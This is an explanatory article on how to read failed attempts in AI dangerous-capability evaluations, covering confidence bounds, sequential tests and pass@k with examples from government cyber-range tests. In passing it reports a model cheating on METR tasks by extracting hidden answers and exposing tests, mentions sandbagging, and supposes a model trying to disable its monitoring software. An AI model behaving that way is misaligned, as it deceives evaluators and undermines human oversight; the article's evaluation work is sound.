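# What failed attempts show about the limits of an AI model's capabilities

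## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something?

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, people give an AI model a harmful task under controlled conditions and record whether it succeeds. The task may be to break into a computer network or to help someone make a weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Often the model fails every time. How strongly these failures suggest that the model cannot do the task depends partly on statistics and partly on how the testers set up the test.

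One of AISI's tests, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, which starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, one of the models compared is Claude Opus 4.6, from the developer Anthropic. It made ten attempts, got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, and never reached the end. (AISI does not print the zero. It follows from AISI's statement that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts.)

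Each of those ten runs is a trial, or attempt, meaning one run of a model at a task, scored as success or failure. A zero-success record here means ten failures and no successes. The test configuration is everything the testers hold fixed between trials, including the model, its prompts, its tools, its compute budget and its scaffold. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it use tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original scaffold for The Last Ones as "ReAct-style", meaning that the model repeatedly reasons in text, issues a command and reads the result. The model had the hacking tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

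The success rate, *p*, is the probability that one trial succeeds in a given test configuration. Nobody observes *p* directly, and the fraction of successes in a short test can differ noticeably from it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran The Last Ones on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a new set of ten trials would contain no successes with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the same test would produce a record like that of Opus 4.6 about one time in three.

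A success rate can also refer to a set of tasks. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 at the hardest stage of a benchmark built on 41 different flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. This score is evidence about the model's average success rate on flaws of this kind, but it gives much less information about any single flaw.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

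A single success shows that a model can do something, whereas saying that it cannot is a claim about every possible attempt, including those nobody has made. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if it is given a way in and told to attack. The nine failures did not weaken that conclusion, but they matter for judging how reliable the attack would be.

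The success does have to be valid. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and found that its measurement of the model depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating runs. Such a run shows an ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

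Milder flaws in a test don't invalidate a success, but they reduce what it proves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router had let the attacking model pose as a machine inside the network and skip a stage of the intended defence. The network the models beat was therefore strong, but slightly weaker than AISI had intended.

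Tests therefore naturally produce lower bounds on what a model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that even the Zero Energy result "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved that result, and might also have turned some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures into successes.

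A developer who proposes to release a model because it is too weak to be dangerous is claiming that its abilities stop short of some level. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given context, make that claim explicit. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls it an inability argument. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that people make the same argument implicitly whenever they cite capability evaluations to show that a system is safe, and adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

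Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Testers use prompting, tools, compute or further training to get a model to show what it can do, a process called elicitation. But there is no principled way, they say, to tell whether testers have elicited the model's best performance. Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory error. With a new scaffold built by another team, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

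This example is strong evidence against treating 5% as a limit on GPT-4 Turbo under any scaffold, but it doesn't suggest that 5% was a bad estimate of the success rate under the first one. Repeated trials can support the claim that the success rate in one test configuration is below a given value, and statistics can quantify how strongly they support it. More trials in that configuration do not establish the much larger claim that nobody could get the model to do the task.

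Barnett and Thiergart accept that failed attempts could in principle support the larger claim where the worry is misuse by people, provided that the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do. Testers might have that advantage if, for example, they alone could retrain the model or use a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall well short of this condition. They also think that meeting it would not help where the worry is a model acting on its own, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might fail the test on purpose (known as sandbagging).

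### Why inability needs a threshold

Even within one test configuration, "cannot" is too strong if it means a success rate of exactly zero. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, all greater than zero. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it is also greater than zero. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that in theory any answer could eventually appear. In practice, many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which makes some answers impossible. But a tester who sees only a sample of outputs cannot tell an impossible answer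 from a very rare one.

Most of these tiny probabilities are of no interest. A model that guesses a random 20-digit code by typing digits at random succeeds with probability $10^{-20}$, and nobody would say that it can crack codes. So Kim and colleagues, who study small models on mathematics questions, count a question as within a model's reach only if the success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. In their experiments, they count a question as out of reach when all 256 sampled answers are wrong. They calculate that this result gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%, so even 256 straight failures are not quite enough to rule out a success rate above the 1% threshold.

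A usable claim that a model cannot do a task means that its success rate in a specific test configuration is below a stated threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold based on how much harm one success would do and how many attempts an attacker could make, because the test data cannot determine it. With a threshold of 1%, a model that succeeds in one trial out of 200 counts as unable to do the task, yet someone who ran it a thousand times should expect about five successes.

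### When failures are evidence of absence

John D. Cook argues in a blog post that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is very good evidence that dodos are extinct, but not proof. Biologists believed that the coelacanth, a fish then known only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. Several of Cook's readers replied that the absence counts only if someone has looked. A search of one back garden, for example, would be almost no evidence that dodos are extinct.

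Probability theory makes the readers' point precise. Failures count against a capability to the extent that they would have been unlikely had the model possessed it. Take two hypotheses about a model that has just failed ten times. On the first, its success rate is 20%; on the second, 1%. If the trials are independent and the rate stays the same throughout, the probability of ten failures is $(1-p)^{10}$:

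| Success rate *p* | Probability of ten failures in ten trials |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.107 |
| 10% | 0.349 |
| 1% | 0.904 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 |

The probability of ten failures in ten attempts is 0.904 if the model's success rate is 1% and 0.107 if it is 20%. The ratio of these probabilities, about 8.4, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record supports the lower rate over the higher one. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies a person's prior odds in favour of the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 89%, while someone who was 90% sure of the higher rate should now be close to even.

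The same ten failures barely help to distinguish between lower success rates. The likelihood ratio between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1% is 0.990 / 0.904, or about 1.09. A tester would need about 235 failures in a row to separate those two rates as well as ten failures separate 1% from 20%. One of Cook's readers gave a more extreme example, in which someone draws a marble from a box of a million, puts it back, and repeats this a thousand times without drawing a black one. The chance of that result is 1 if the box holds no black marbles and 0.999 if it holds exactly one, so the result gives almost no reason to prefer "none" to "one".

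Here, one success is much stronger evidence than one failure. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of a 1% success rate over a 20% one by 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. A single success divides those odds by 20, which cancels out about fourteen failures.

Failed attempts are good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model with that capability would have had a fair chance to succeed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a capability of a given size if the model has it. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent trials have a power of 0.893, which is the chance of at least one success. If a fault in the setup cuts the agent off from the network it is supposed to attack, every trial fails whatever the model's ability. The power is then zero and the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand failures don't change the odds that the model has the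 capability. Sandbagging has the same effect, and so does a token budget too small for any model to finish the task.

In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which was built to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. It would have failed there however skilled it was at attacking industrial equipment, so the failure was hardly evidence about that skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had received by May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Because the version had changed, this success does not show that the April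 model already had the skill.

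## How low a success rate does a run of failures establish?

Claude Opus 4.6's ten straight failures at The Last Ones would be very unlikely if its success rate were 50%, but not if it were 10%. Testers summarize this kind of comparison in a single number, the upper confidence bound. They compute it from the data using a method whose result falls below the true success rate at most a stated share of the time, usually 5%.

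When every trial fails, the calculation is short. If *n* trials are independent and share the same success rate *p*, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten failures, $0.05^{1/10}$ is about 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. A model with any higher success rate would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. (Trials that tend to fail together support a weaker bound.)

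Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so *p* is roughly $2.996/n$, or $3/n$. This approximation, known as the rule of three, is always slightly above the exact bound, which makes it a cautious estimate.

| Failures, with no successes | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
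| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

It takes 299 straight failures to establish a success rate below 1%, and 2,995 to establish one below 0.1%. Each attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, so 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion.

Extra trials narrow the interval faster when a model has had no successes than when it sometimes succeeds. Cook explains that the interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when there are no successes, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ around a rate such as 40%. Running four times as many trials therefore cuts the zero-success bound to about a quarter, but only halves the interval around 40%.

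Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and adds that it also works for a subgroup of patients, with *n* as the subgroup's size. Similarly, if an AI model fails ten times on each of ten tasks, the hundred failures together give an upper bound of 2.95% on its average success rate across those tasks, but the ten failures on any one task give a bound of 25.9% for that task.

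The article also describes how regulators can misread the rule. They use it to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit on the rate rather than an estimate of it. Similarly, ten failures are too few to exclude the possibility that Opus 4.6 completes the attack a quarter of the time, but they don't suggest that it does.

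When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Only the number of patients enters the formula, so a hundred failures on an AI test give the same bound whether the test is good or has no power to detect the capability.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

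Statistical software often gives a higher limit for the same record because it computes a two-sided interval by default. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, which gives 30.8% for ten failures and 3.6% for a hundred. The one-sided bound allows the full 5% chance of setting the upper limit too low, which is the error that matters here.

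Both numbers are correct, but a report should specify which one it gives and at what confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a zero-event formula over the rule of three because the formula allows confidence levels other than 95%. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the equation. Ten failures then give a one-sided bound of 36.9%, and 459 failures are needed to bring the bound below 1%.

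### When a few trials succeed

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the zero-success bound to records with some successes. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the one-sided upper bound is the rate at which a result that low or lower would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

When *k* = 0, only the term $(1-p)^n$ remains, so the earlier formula is a special case. The lower bound is the success rate at which the chance of *k* or more successes is 5%.

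A few successes raise the upper bound quickly. For a hundred trials, the bound is 2.95% with no successes, 4.7% with one, 6.2% with two and 7.6% with three. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones gives a lower bound of 0.5% and an upper bound of 39.4%. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten give bounds of 8.7% and 60.7%. A success rate of 15% is therefore compatible with both Mythos Preview's results and Opus 4.6's ten failures, so the completion counts alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better attacker.

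Many evaluators use a simpler method, which approximates the distribution of the observed success rate by a normal curve. If $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of trials that succeeded, the two-sided 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

When every attempt fails, $\hat{p}$ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that the model can never succeed, even if it had failed only ten times, or once. The formula goes wrong because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed fraction, and a fraction of zero implies no variation. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much they vary, fails for the same reason, because every resample of ten failures is another ten failures.

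The Wilson interval has a nonzero width even when every attempt fails. It includes each candidate rate *p* for which the observed fraction lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error computed from *p* itself. A candidate rate of 10% therefore implies some variation even if the testers saw only failures. With no successes in *n* attempts, the upper end of the interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, where *z* is 1.96. For ten failures, this is 27.8%.

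Simulations show how often these intervals contain the true rate, which is called their coverage. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). Even with 100 trials, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than they need to be.

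The second set comes from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. Arawjo fixed twelve true success rates between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. For 95% intervals, the coverage was:

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst combination |
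|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The normal approximation does much worse here than in the first set, probably because many of Arawjo's rates lie near 0 or 1, where its interval tends to shrink to zero width. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, ten trials will all fail in 82% of tests, and the resulting interval from 0 to 0 will miss the true rate. The ranking was the same when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true value, with coverage of 90.6% for the normal approximation, 95.8% for Wilson and 97.5% for Clopper-Pearson.

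Arawjo also recommends Wilson, whose intervals were about 9% narrower than Clopper-Pearson's on average. That is sensible advice for a typical benchmark score, but less suitable for a claim that a dangerous capability is rare. Such a claim depends on the upper limit when the true rate is low, and an average over all rates can hide errors there. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound (*z* = 1.645) gives 21.3% for ten failures in ten attempts, but a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, not 5%. At the exact bound of 25.9%, the chance of ten straight failures is 5%, so the exact bound is the better choice for records with no successes.

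Evalstats reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, a cutoff that Arawjo says is only loosely based on the simulations. The exact bound is valid for any sample size, but after three failures in three trials it only limits the success rate to at most 63%, which is of little use.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions, whatever the model's true success rate is. An upper bound of 1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the success rate is below 1%, although Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often misread confidence intervals this way.

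Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand models ten times each, and every model has a true success rate of 30%. About 28 of them will fail all ten trials, because $0.7^{10}$ is 0.028, and the laboratory will report a 95% upper confidence bound of 25.9% for each. All of those bounds are wrong, because they are below 30%. The other 972 or so models will succeed at least once and receive correct bounds of 39.4% or more. The procedure is therefore right for about 97% of the models, which meets its 95% guarantee, even though it is wrong for every model that failed all ten trials.

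The probability that a particular bound is right depends on the mix of models being tested. If half of them succeed 30% of the time and half only 0.1% of the time, fewer than 3% of the models that fail all ten attempts will be the more capable kind. If 99 out of 100 models are the more capable kind, they will make up about 74% of those that fail all ten. To give a probability for one model, testers have to state how likely they thought each success rate was before the test, as in a Bayesian analysis. Even if the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, the model is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because a rate below 1% may still be dangerous.

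### How often a weak model passes

A test of 299 trials that clears a model only if every trial fails has 95% power against a threshold success rate of 1%, meaning that a model with that rate will succeed at least once 95% of the time. The test must also clear models that are weak, but it does this less reliably. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and so not being cleared.

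Testers can plan a longer test that allows one or two chance successes. Each of the three designs below has about a 5% chance of clearing a model whose success rate is exactly 1%.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 0.5% | Chance of clearing a model at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |

Allowing one success requires 174 more trials and cuts the chance of rejecting the model with a 0.1% success rate from 26% to 8%. A model with a 0.5% success rate is unlikely to pass under any of the designs, even though its rate is only half the threshold. A developer who expects a model's success rate to fall just below a danger threshold would need a far larger test to show it.

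One success in 299 trials, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. How strongly that success suggests a higher rate depends on which rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark of 520 prompts that try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose the model does so either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If it never produces harmful output on the benchmark, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it does so once, the result still favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful outputs.

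When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while a single harmful output favours the higher one by about 1.5. Kaur concludes that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the rates being compared are high enough, and weaker when they are low. At 1%, both results favour the lower rate, the clean record more strongly, so Kaur's conclusion does not mean that a clean record can cancel a real success.

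A test can also be made more powerful without running more trials. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which people adapt their attacks as they go, that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be nine times as likely if the model were safe than if it were unsafe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a single harmful output to favour a harmful-output rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. The campaign's failure is informative only because its success rates against safe and unsafe models differ. If it succeeded 90% of the time against both, its failure would not help distinguish them.

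### Stopping when the results look good

The designs in the table work only if testers choose one before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one success, and decide to continue to 473 because that design allows one. For a model with a true success rate of exactly 1%, the chance of being cleared at the first stage is 5.0%. The chance of one success in the first 299 trials and none in the next 174 is another 2.6%, so the total error is 7.6%. If they extend again to 628 trials after two successes, the total error reaches 9.3%. With no limit on such extensions, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

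Looking at the results early causes errors only if testers give the model a second chance after a bad result without accounting for that chance. Testers who allow no successes can safely stop at the first one, because no later result could clear the model. One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With three looks at 1.67% each, the first could clear a model only after 408 failures instead of 299. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential testing to AI models, cites designs of this kind from clinical trials.

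The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets testers check the results after every trial. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether a change has made an AI agent less reliable, but the test works equally well for assessing a dangerous capability. Testers first choose two success rates they want to tell apart, say 1% and 10%, and the error rate they will accept in each direction, say 5%. They then keep a running total, which starts at zero and is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two success rates.

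A success is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%, so each success adds $\ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303$ to the total. A failure is slightly less likely at 10%, so each failure adds $\ln(0.90/0.99) = -0.095$. After every trial, the testers compare the total with two boundaries:

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is the accepted chance of flagging a model whose rate is 1%, and β is the accepted chance of clearing one whose rate is 10%. With both at 5%, the boundaries are +2.944 and −2.944. If the total reaches the upper boundary, the testers stop and flag the model. If it reaches the lower one, they stop and clear it. Otherwise they run another trial.

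A model that never succeeds crosses the lower boundary and is cleared after 31 failures. A fixed test that allows no successes would need 29 failures to exclude a success rate of 10%, only two fewer. One success offsets about 24 failures, so a model that succeeds once is cleared after 56 failures. If a second success comes before the eighteenth failure, the total crosses the upper boundary and the test ends with the model flagged.

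A fixed test that keeps both error rates under 5% needs 61 trials and allows two successes. Wald's test takes about 40 trials on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 24 if it is 10%. *AgentAssay* gives the example of an agent that should succeed 90% of the time but may have dropped to 80%. In that example, the fixed test needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test needs an average of about 52 if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it is 80%. *AgentAssay* also cites a theorem that no other sequential test with the same error limits needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates.

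The test distinguishes between two rates and is less informative about the rates in between. At a true rate of about 4%, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test is about as likely to flag the model as to clear it. Clearing a model therefore supports the claim that its rate is below 10%, but not that it is as low as 1%. How much the test shortens an evaluation also depends on how far apart the two rates are. Similarly, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, notes that a sequential method may need almost the whole benchmark to separate two models whose scores are close.

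### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities, and each bound has its own chance of being wrong. Suppose a model has 20 capabilities, each with a success rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested independently in 299 trials. The chance that at least one test wrongly clears its capability is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the 20 tests, giving each 0.25%. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5% even if the errors are related. Testers now need 597 failures per capability instead of 299 to establish a success rate below 1%, and a hundred failures support an upper bound of 5.8% instead of 2.95%. The number of trials per capability only doubles because it grows with the logarithm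 of the number of tests.

The Šidák correction is slightly less strict. If the tests are independent, each can have an error rate of $1 - 0.95^{1/20}$, or 0.256%, so each capability needs three fewer failures. Arawjo recommends it for comparing several models on fewer than 100 items. In those simulations, all the intervals contained their true values at once at least 95% of the time on average for every type of data and sample size, though the rate was 89.7% in the worst single combination.

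Testers need a correction for multiple tests if they publish 20 bounds and want 95% confidence that all of them are right. They don't need one if they are only deciding whether to release the model and every capability must pass. A model with a success rate of 1% or more on even one capability can be released by mistake only if that capability passes its test, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

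If a model must pass the test for every capability, even a weak model may well fail at least one. A model with a success rate of 0.1% on each of the 20 capabilities has a 74% chance of getting through any one test of 299 trials without a success, but only about a 0.25% chance of getting through all 20. Its developer would almost certainly have at least one success to explain, and would need tests that allow for a few.

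## What does the bound mean for someone who can try many times?

An upper bound of 1% limits the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker may make hundreds of attempts. Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

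$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A model with a 30% success rate has a 97.2% chance ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 0.0006% chance ($0.3^{10}$) of succeeding in all ten.

### Estimating the two measures from a test

The standard estimate of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Testers run *n* trials, where *n* is at least *k*, count the successes *c*, and calculate

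$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials, drawn from the *n*, that contain only failures. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Those ten attempts contain 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate, here $1-0.7^5$, or 83.2%. Chen and colleagues prove the bias, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm it. The estimate is too low on average because pass@k flattens out as *p* rises, so a test that understates *p* lowers the estimate by more than an equally large overstatement raises it. For a dangerous capability, this error makes the model look safer than it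 is.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds. For Mythos Preview, 3 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6.7%. Squaring the observed rate of 30% would give 9%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

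Both estimates assume that the trials are independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against breaking this assumption by counting the test cases that check one program as separate attempts to write it.

When every trial fails, every group contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@k is zero for any *k* up to *n*, whether *n* is ten or ten thousand. The estimated standard error is also zero, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, so it is as misleading here as the normal approximation's interval from 0 to 0. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures at The Last Ones give an estimated pass@10 of 0%. But ten failures do not exclude a true success rate of 20%, and at that rate its real pass@10 would be 89%.

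The estimate is also undefined when *k* is larger than *n*. For example, ten trials contain no group of eleven. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that results from *n* attempts per task usually do not determine the average pass@k for *k* larger than *n*, however many tasks the testers add. Predicting it therefore requires further assumptions.

### How failures limit the chance of later success

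An upper bound remains available when the estimate is zero or undefined. After *n* failures, the 95% bound on the success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so each future attempt fails with probability at least $0.05^{1/n}$. If the future attempts are independent and use the same test configuration, all *k* of them fail with probability at least $0.05^{k/n}$. Therefore

$$\text{pass@}k \le 1 - 0.05^{k/n}$$

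The confidence level is still 95%. pass@k rises whenever *p* rises, so the bound on pass@k is correct whenever the bound on *p* is correct. The result depends only on the ratio of future attempts to observed failures:

| Failures observed | Bound for 1 future attempt | For 10 | For 100 | For 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 25.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |
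| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

When *k* equals *n*, the bound is always 95%. Kim and colleagues count a question as out of reach after 256 wrong answers, but those wrong answers only limit the chance of a correct answer in another 256 attempts to 95%.

The true success rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but even a rate well below the bound can still leave a substantial chance that an attacker succeeds in as many attempts as the test had trials. A model with a success rate of 6.7% has an even chance of failing all ten trials in a test, and an even chance of succeeding at least once in an attacker's next ten attempts. The chance of both happening is one in four.

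To bring the bound on pass@k down to 5%, testers need

$$\frac{n}{k} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

failures for each future attempt. That is 585 failures to cover ten attempts and 5,841 to cover a hundred. A bound of 1% takes about 298 failures per future attempt. At The Last Ones, the 585 trials needed to cover an attacker's ten attempts could use 58.5 billion tokens.

Testers can get a weaker guarantee with far fewer trials. Suppose a developer releases a model only if every trial fails, and an attacker then makes *k* attempts. With about seven trials per future attempt, the chance that the developer releases the model and the attacker then succeeds is below 5%, whatever the model's success rate. Seven is smaller than 58 because this calculation counts a model that succeeds during testing as harmless, since the developer does not release it. The result is therefore useful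 for judging a release policy in advance, but it does not put a 5% limit on pass@k for a model that has already failed every trial.

### Which measure fits which threat

pass@k describes an attacker who can retry cheaply and can recognise success. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the result of picking the best of *k* outputs with the help of an oracle that already knows the tests. Someone breaking into a computer network often has such an oracle for free, because they can see whether they control the machine. Someone who wants a model to ignore its safety training can also usually tell when a prompt has worked, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* uses the same formula for repeated attempts of that kind.

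An attacker who plans to retry may also want a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's outputs are. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A limit estimated from failures at the best temperature for one attempt can therefore be too low for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at a higher temperature.

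Reliability matters more when a failure has serious consequences for whoever makes the attempt. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, uses pass^k because operators need consistent behaviour and cannot simply retry. Reliability can also matter for a threat. If a model tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and its first failure alerts the people in charge, it gets only one attempt and the relevant number is *p*. If a fraud works only when three forged documents all pass inspection, the relevant number is pass^3.

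A run of failures is much stronger evidence against a threat that needs repeated success than against one that needs a single success. Ten failures limit *p* to at most 25.9%, so the chance of three successes in a row is at most 1.7%. But the chance of at least one success in three attempts could still be as high as 59%. A developer who argues that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous therefore has to show that an attacker could not try again.

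Many threats fall between these extremes. If a system locks an account after three failed attempts, the measure is pass@3, and the attacker's patience makes no difference. Defences often work less predictably than that. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, and that nothing else limits the number of attempts. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

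$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts and has no risk of exposure will succeed eventually. If one failure in ten leads to exposure, the overall chance of success falls to 9.2%, and if half of them do, it falls to 2.0%. This overall chance rises with *p*, so testers can use an upper confidence bound for *p* in the formula to get an upper bound on the chance that the whole campaign succeeds. After ten failed attempts in testing, that bound is 78% if one failure in ten leads to exposure.

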